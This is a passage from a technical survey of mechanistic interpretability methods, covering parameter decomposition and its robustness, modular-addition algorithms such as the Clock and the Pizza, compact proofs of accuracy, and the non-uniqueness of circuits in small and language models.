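The requirement has to be this strict because a looser one could be met by a useless decomposition that is just a lookup table of the training data. Such a decomposition has one component for each training input, which produces the right output for that input and is marked as important only there. An extra component makes the total equal the original weights. Each training input then needs only one component, and removing all the others still leaves the right output.

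Components that each give the right output alone can give the wrong one when combined. Suppose the model has a single linear layer and should output 4 on the first input and 6 on the second. Component A gives 4 on the first input, and component B gives 6 on the second. Nothing constrains what B gives on the first input. If it gives 3, the merged model outputs 7 instead of 4. The any-combination requirement rules out this decomposition because adding B changes the output on the first input, where B is supposed to be unimportant.

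### How far the decomposition meets the condition

The argument is sound if the requirement holds, but the decomposed language model meets it only approximately. Bushnaq and colleagues attacked the decomposition with an adversary that could change only the parts marked as unimportant, and gave it more and more steps to find harmful masks.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
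|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 320 steps, the masked model is therefore assigning high probability to the wrong tokens.

Complete robustness is too much to expect, because an adversary can exploit random interference from unused subcomponents without showing that the decomposition missed a mechanism. Suppose 1,000 unused subcomponents each add or subtract 0.01 from a logit. Together they usually change it by about 0.3, but an adversary that removes all the negative ones can raise it by about 5. To limit such attacks, Bushnaq and colleagues made the adversary use the same masks for all 128 texts in the test, which makes the failure after 320 steps harder to attribute to random interference.

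However, merging two explanations adds a particular set of subcomponents at full strength and doesn't require the worst possible masks. The loss is 2.94 when each position keeps only its own important subcomponents and 2.72 when every position keeps all of them, so many combinations in between may work well. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for merging. They suggest judging robustness by the combinations that researchers are likely to use.

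The condition could be tested directly by merging the princess and prince graphs. The resulting 215 subcomponents should still predict "her" after "princess" and "his" after "prince".

Even a successful merger would only show which subcomponents are enough for a set of inputs. A global claim must also cover when each one matters, and here that information is in the network that predicts causal importance. Going by its published dimensions, this network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. It also reads the text in both directions. For a few subcomponents, such as the one for "it is", the researchers have replaced the network's predictions with a rule people can understand. For most of the others, they have only a short label written by a language model after seeing examples.

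### What the graphs leave out

Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish an attribution graph from a computational graph. A computational graph contains the functions that connect its nodes, so it can calculate an output from an input. An attribution graph records only how strongly one node influenced another on one prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs are attribution graphs and that their explanations are therefore local and incomplete.

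Gradients can also misestimate the size of an effect. Suppose one subcomponent pair gives a position an attention score of 6, and the only other position scores 0. The first position gets 99.75% of the attention. The softmax function is almost flat at that point, so multiplying the gradient by the score gives an estimated contribution of only 1.5 percentage points for the pair. Removing the pair would reduce the share to 50%, a drop more than 30 times as large as the estimate.

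A full account would also have to explain how subcomponents interact inside the MLP neurons, where the effect of one can depend on many others. As a first check, the researchers measured how often pairs of subcomponents have large effects on the same neurons at the same time. In the first MLP layer, most pairs hardly interacted. Many of the strong interactions were within groups of related subcomponents or involved a few subcomponents that interact with almost all the others. This is encouraging, but the measure is crude and doesn't show how the interactions affect the output.

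Reading connections directly from the weights would bring back interference, because virtual weights between subcomponents will contain it too, as Turner and colleagues point out on the Transformer Circuits Thread. In this model, about 10,000 subcomponents share a residual stream of only 768 dimensions.

### Decomposing only the part that matters

Decomposing this small model took 400,000 training steps, and the largest current models are thousands of times bigger. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, July 2026) proposes decomposing only the mechanisms that a model uses on a chosen set of inputs.

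The usual method needs more than a few inputs. Christensen and Smith ran it on two sentences about athletes and found subcomponents in GPT-2 small that link Kobe Bryant to basketball and Tiger Woods to golf. But a few sentences use only some of the directions in the model's activations and don't constrain what the subcomponents do in the others, so removing the subcomponents can have unpredictable effects on other text.

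Targeted decomposition therefore trains on two streams of text. On the target text, a few subcomponents must reproduce the model's output while an adversary removes varying amounts of everything else. On ordinary text, a catch-all component that holds the rest of each weight matrix stays fully on. The importance penalty applies to both streams, which discourages subcomponents from interfering with ordinary text.

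After checking the method on toy models, Vigouroux and Sharkey applied it to the four-layer language model and two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". Decomposing both lines together gave 77 subcomponents. They then decomposed each line separately and found close matches for 69 of the 77. Of these, 18 matched only the numpy decomposition, 19 only the pandas one, and 32 both. This supports the idea that explanations can be merged, but comparing subcomponents doesn't test whether a merged model gives the right outputs.

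They also decomposed everything the model uses for CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. This took about 7% as much computation as the full decomposition and gave 1,638 subcomponents. A model containing only these had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried.

In a 12-layer model, the lines "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd" gave 248 subcomponents. Removing those specific to one line stopped the model from completing it and hardly affected other text. The researchers also swapped the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents, and the model then wrote "import numpy as pd" and "import pandas as np". They chose both pairs in advance and tried no others. Training didn't optimise for such swaps, so their success is good evidence that these subcomponents store the two associations.

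A targeted decomposition suits a global claim with a limited domain, since the target text defines that domain. But the text must be broad enough to cover it, because the subcomponents describe only the activations the text produces. The decomposition may also miss redundant mechanisms. If the model has two ways to complete a line and one is enough, training may leave the other in the catch-all component. Vigouroux and Sharkey also warn that short memorised lines are easy to edit and that knowledge about the world will probably be harder.

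In *Weights Read and Write Features* (September 2026), other researchers propose a more scalable version of the full decomposition that ties the subcomponents to features in the model's activations.

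## Checking a claim meant to hold for every input

Attribution graphs, tables of virtual weights and parameter decomposition all lead to a proposed mechanism. A reader can check that mechanism in much the same way, whichever method produced it:

1. State the domain, including the models the claim covers. "This network adds by rotating around a circle" needs less evidence than "networks trained to add do so by rotating around a circle".
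2. Work out what the claim implies for inputs nobody has tried, and write it down before running the model. The best predictions are ones that a rival explanation wouldn't make, such as the error on long lists that Gao and colleagues predicted for their sparse code model.
3. Test the connections as well as the outputs. Perturbation tests of attribution graphs do this for one prompt.
4. Measure what the claim leaves unexplained, and find out what the model does without that part.

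Researchers often do the third step too loosely, keeping every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, even those the circuit doesn't list. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this with keeping only the listed connections and found that the looser test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

### Modular addition, read from the weights

Modular addition wraps around after a fixed number, as hours do on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out its algorithm from the weights. They could also check their account on every possible input, because there are only 12,769. The network was trained on 30% of the input pairs. It memorised those first and only much later learned to answer the rest, a delay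 known as grokking.

The sum 5 + 4 = 2 (modulo 7) shows the algorithm on a smaller scale. The seven numbers sit evenly around a circle, 51.4 degrees apart, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. The angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9, the position of 2.

The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle. Its attention and MLP layers then combine the two numbers using standard identities:

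cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here w is 2πk/P, where P is the modulus and k is a whole number called the frequency. Finally, the output matrices give each candidate answer c a logit proportional to

cos(w(a + b − c))

which is largest when c is the right answer. The network does this at several frequencies and adds the results. For 5 + 4 (modulo 7), two frequencies give these logits:

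| Candidate answer | k = 1 | k = 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The second frequency increases the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer from 0.38 to 1.60. With 113 numbers, a single frequency would give a lead of only 0.0015; the trained network used five frequencies.

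If this account is right, ten directions should be enough to reconstruct the matrix that maps the MLP neurons to the logits, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Those ten directions reproduced the matrix with an error below 0.55% of its size. Along each direction, the predicted cosine or sine of a + b explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

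Nanda and colleagues then tested the part they had not explained. Removing all but the five frequencies from the logits reduced the loss by 70%, while removing any one of the five raised it sharply. When they kept only the neuron activity outside the ten directions, the loss was 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from uniform guessing.

This is about as complete as a global claim gets. The researchers showed what the MLP layer computes, but they did not explain how its ReLU neurons multiply two numbers.

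### The Clock and the Pizza

The account of that network doesn't apply to all similar networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called Nanda's algorithm the Clock and found a different one, the Pizza, in networks whose attention is fixed and uniform.

A Pizza network averages the two points on the circle. For 5 + 4 (modulo 7), the midpoint is at 231.4 degrees and 0.90 of the way from the centre to the edge. Doubling the angle gives 462.9 degrees, the same result as before. The MLP layer can do the doubling with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons. The logit is now

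|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and it makes the algorithm weak when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, though the sums are 8 and 10.

Both kinds of network can answer every sum correctly, so overall accuracy cannot distinguish them. Zhong and colleagues restricted each network to one circle at a time. The fixed-attention network's accuracy then fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the Pizza account predicts, while the ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. In the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the Clock formula explained 75%.

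They then trained many networks with different widths and different amounts of variable attention. More variable attention favoured the Clock and greater width favoured the Pizza, though some networks seemed to mix the two. The numbers formed circles in only 34% of the one-layer networks, so neither account covers the majority. The frequencies also vary between training runs. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how they emerge through a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which the random starting weights favour some frequencies over others.

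Later work corrected the Pizza account too. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) explained how the MLP layer doubles the angle. Each neuron contributes the area of one rectangle under a curve, and their sum approximates an integral proportional to cos(w(a + b − c)). They also found that the Clock formula fitted a Pizza network's logits better than the Pizza formula did, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. The cause was a weaker component in each neuron at twice its main frequency, which helps most where the Pizza signal is weakest. Fitting formulas to the final logits alone would therefore have identified the wrong algorithm.

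McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. Each frequency narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and only the right answer is in every group. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, where the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 determine any whole number below 91. The Clock and the Pizza can still be called different algorithms at a finer level of detail. A claim that two models "use the same algorithm" should therefore specify the level of detail.

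### Guarantees without running every input

Checking every input soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) used an understanding of a model's weights to prove a minimum accuracy for the model, with far less computation than checking every input.

The networks have one attention head and no MLP layer, and they pick the largest of four integers from 0 to 63, so there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. The weights show a simple mechanism in which the head gives each integer about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller integer, then copies what it attends to.

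To turn an explanation into a proof, the researchers write a program that reads the weights and counts the inputs the network is certain to get right. Where the explanation doesn't determine what the network does, the program assumes the worst case. Suppose the explained part gives the right answer a lead of 4. If the unexplained weights can reduce the lead by at most 3, the network is certain to be right. If they might reduce it by 5, the program counts the input as wrong even if the network would answer it correctly, so a bad explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false.

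Gross and colleagues tried 102 such proofs on 151 networks. The table gives averages for three of them.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.9% | 2³⁰ |
| Treat the QK and OV circuits separately, and check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Also use the head's preference for larger numbers to combine cases | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |

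The last column estimates how many free numbers someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour, given the explanation. Running the network on every input gives a perfect guarantee but no understanding, so the length of a proof matters as well as its guarantee. The second proof needs about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five points lower.

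Small unexplained weights can ruin a short proof. In these networks, one pattern in the table of attention scores between numbers is about 620 times as strong as the next. But the table is the product of several matrices, and when the researchers approximated each matrix separately, the proof had to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. As a simplified example, if each of four factors could be 10% too large, their product could be 46% too large, and with ten factors, 159%. In a real network most such errors probably cancel, but a proof has to show that they do, and Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short argument for this exists. Adversarial ablation of subcomponents has the same problem with unused parts.

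The method has settled one dispute. Several research teams had studied small networks that combine two reorderings of a list into one. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) proposed one algorithm, and a later paper proposed another, based on sets of reorderings called cosets. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found structure that both papers had missed and tested the explanations on 100 networks trained to combine reorderings of five objects. The new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time needed to run every input, while the coset explanation gave a guaranteed minimum of 0% for all 100. Many of the networks without a good guarantee had weights that did not fit the new explanation.

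Ordinary interventions had not exposed the problem. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiments used to support the coset explanation on a network where it could not be true, and the results still appeared to support it.

A weak guarantee is poor evidence against an explanation, however, because the weakness may come from the proof. Without one algebraic shortcut, the 70.2% in the table falls to 34.9%, although the explanation is the same. Similarly, Yip and colleagues could prove only upper bounds of 0.48 to 0.70 on the relative error of their integral, when the true error was 0.03 to 0.05. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for grading the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, but the published proofs cover single-layer networks and tasks with an exact definition of the right answer, so they are not yet an option for a language model.

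### Many circuits for one task

Most claims about language models rest on a weaker test, which checks whether a small part of the model can do the task alone. Many different parts can pass it. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for a set of connections that could perform indirect object identification with all other connections set to zero. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet the model chose the right name every time with either set. Across 20 searches, only 11 of the 7,382 connections found were in every set.

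The task makes this easy because it only requires one name to score higher than another. GPT-2 has more than 32,000 connections in this description, and a vast number of small subsets of them can produce a large enough lead. Chen and colleagues prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that there must be such subsets with little overlap.

They conclude that GPT-2 performs the task through many alternative mechanisms that are active when it runs normally. Their smallest example, which suggests a different reading, has three connections: from the input to the first MLP layer, from that layer to the values of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the output. With only these connections, the model chooses the right name 86.7% of the time.

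This is the copy suppression head that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues studied, which lowers the logits of words it attends to. In the full model, it makes the right name less likely. In the three-connection version, the head receives no queries or keys, so it must attend equally to every position. The wrong name appears twice in the prompt and the right name once, so the head probably suppresses the wrong name more. If so, the small circuit succeeds by counting names, which is not how the full model uses this head. Finding many sufficient circuits therefore doesn't show that the model uses many mechanisms.

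Explanations can also be non-unique when researchers can examine every possibility. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute XOR as "either but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". They listed all the candidate circuits and found several that matched a network perfectly. A single circuit could have several consistent interpretations, and different algorithms could score perfectly on an intervention test of the same network.

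Someone who writes "the circuit for indirect object identification" is therefore claiming more than the usual tests can show; "a circuit that performs the task when everything else is set to zero" would be accurate. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could stop requiring an explanation to be unique and ask only that it predict the model's behaviour or help to control it. A mechanism also doesn't have to be a circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points to work from the 1990s that described recurrent networks as finite-state automata, which move between a fixed set of states as they process input.

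The best reply to non-uniqueness is that stricter requirements leave fewer candidates. When Chen and colleagues required their method to match GPT-2's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap between runs was 34%, compared with 6.4% when it only had to pick the right name. Requirements on the weights narrow the candidates further. A circuit chosen for its behaviour can ignore 96% of the connections, but Nanda and colleagues' account of the matrix from neurons to logits leaves less than 0.55% unexplained. An equally complete rival account must describe nearly the same matrix, though it can group or name the parts differently, as McCracken and colleagues do.

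The reply is correct but incomplete, because the weights do not determine how to divide a network into parts. Parameter decomposition must reproduce all the weights it splits, yet it finds noticeably different subcomponents when the random seed changes.

### True, important or predictive

A description can be true of the weights, matter on real data, or predict behaviour on new inputs. Papers often treat evidence for one of these properties as evidence for all three. Each example in the table has only one of them.

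| Description | True of the weights? | Matters on real data? | Predicts behaviour elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda's network also represents numbers at a sixth frequency | Yes | Hardly | No |
| A rule for when one weight in Pythia-70M affects the loss, which passed only on the text used to write it | No | Yes, on that text | No |
| A Pizza network's logits follow the Clock formula | No | No, there is no Clock step to remove | Yes |

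The sixth frequency is plainly visible in the embedding matrix, but later parts of the network barely use it. Nearly all of Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's rules for Pythia-70M failed to hold reliably on new text, and none described what a weight computes. The Clock formula predicts a Pizza network's logits well across all 3,481 sums modulo 59, even though the network uses a different method.

Which of the three matters most depends on what the claim is for. The edge-pixel weights in Pearce and colleagues' digit classifier would have seemed unimportant in a test on ordinary images, but the researchers used them to work out how to make the classifier fail.
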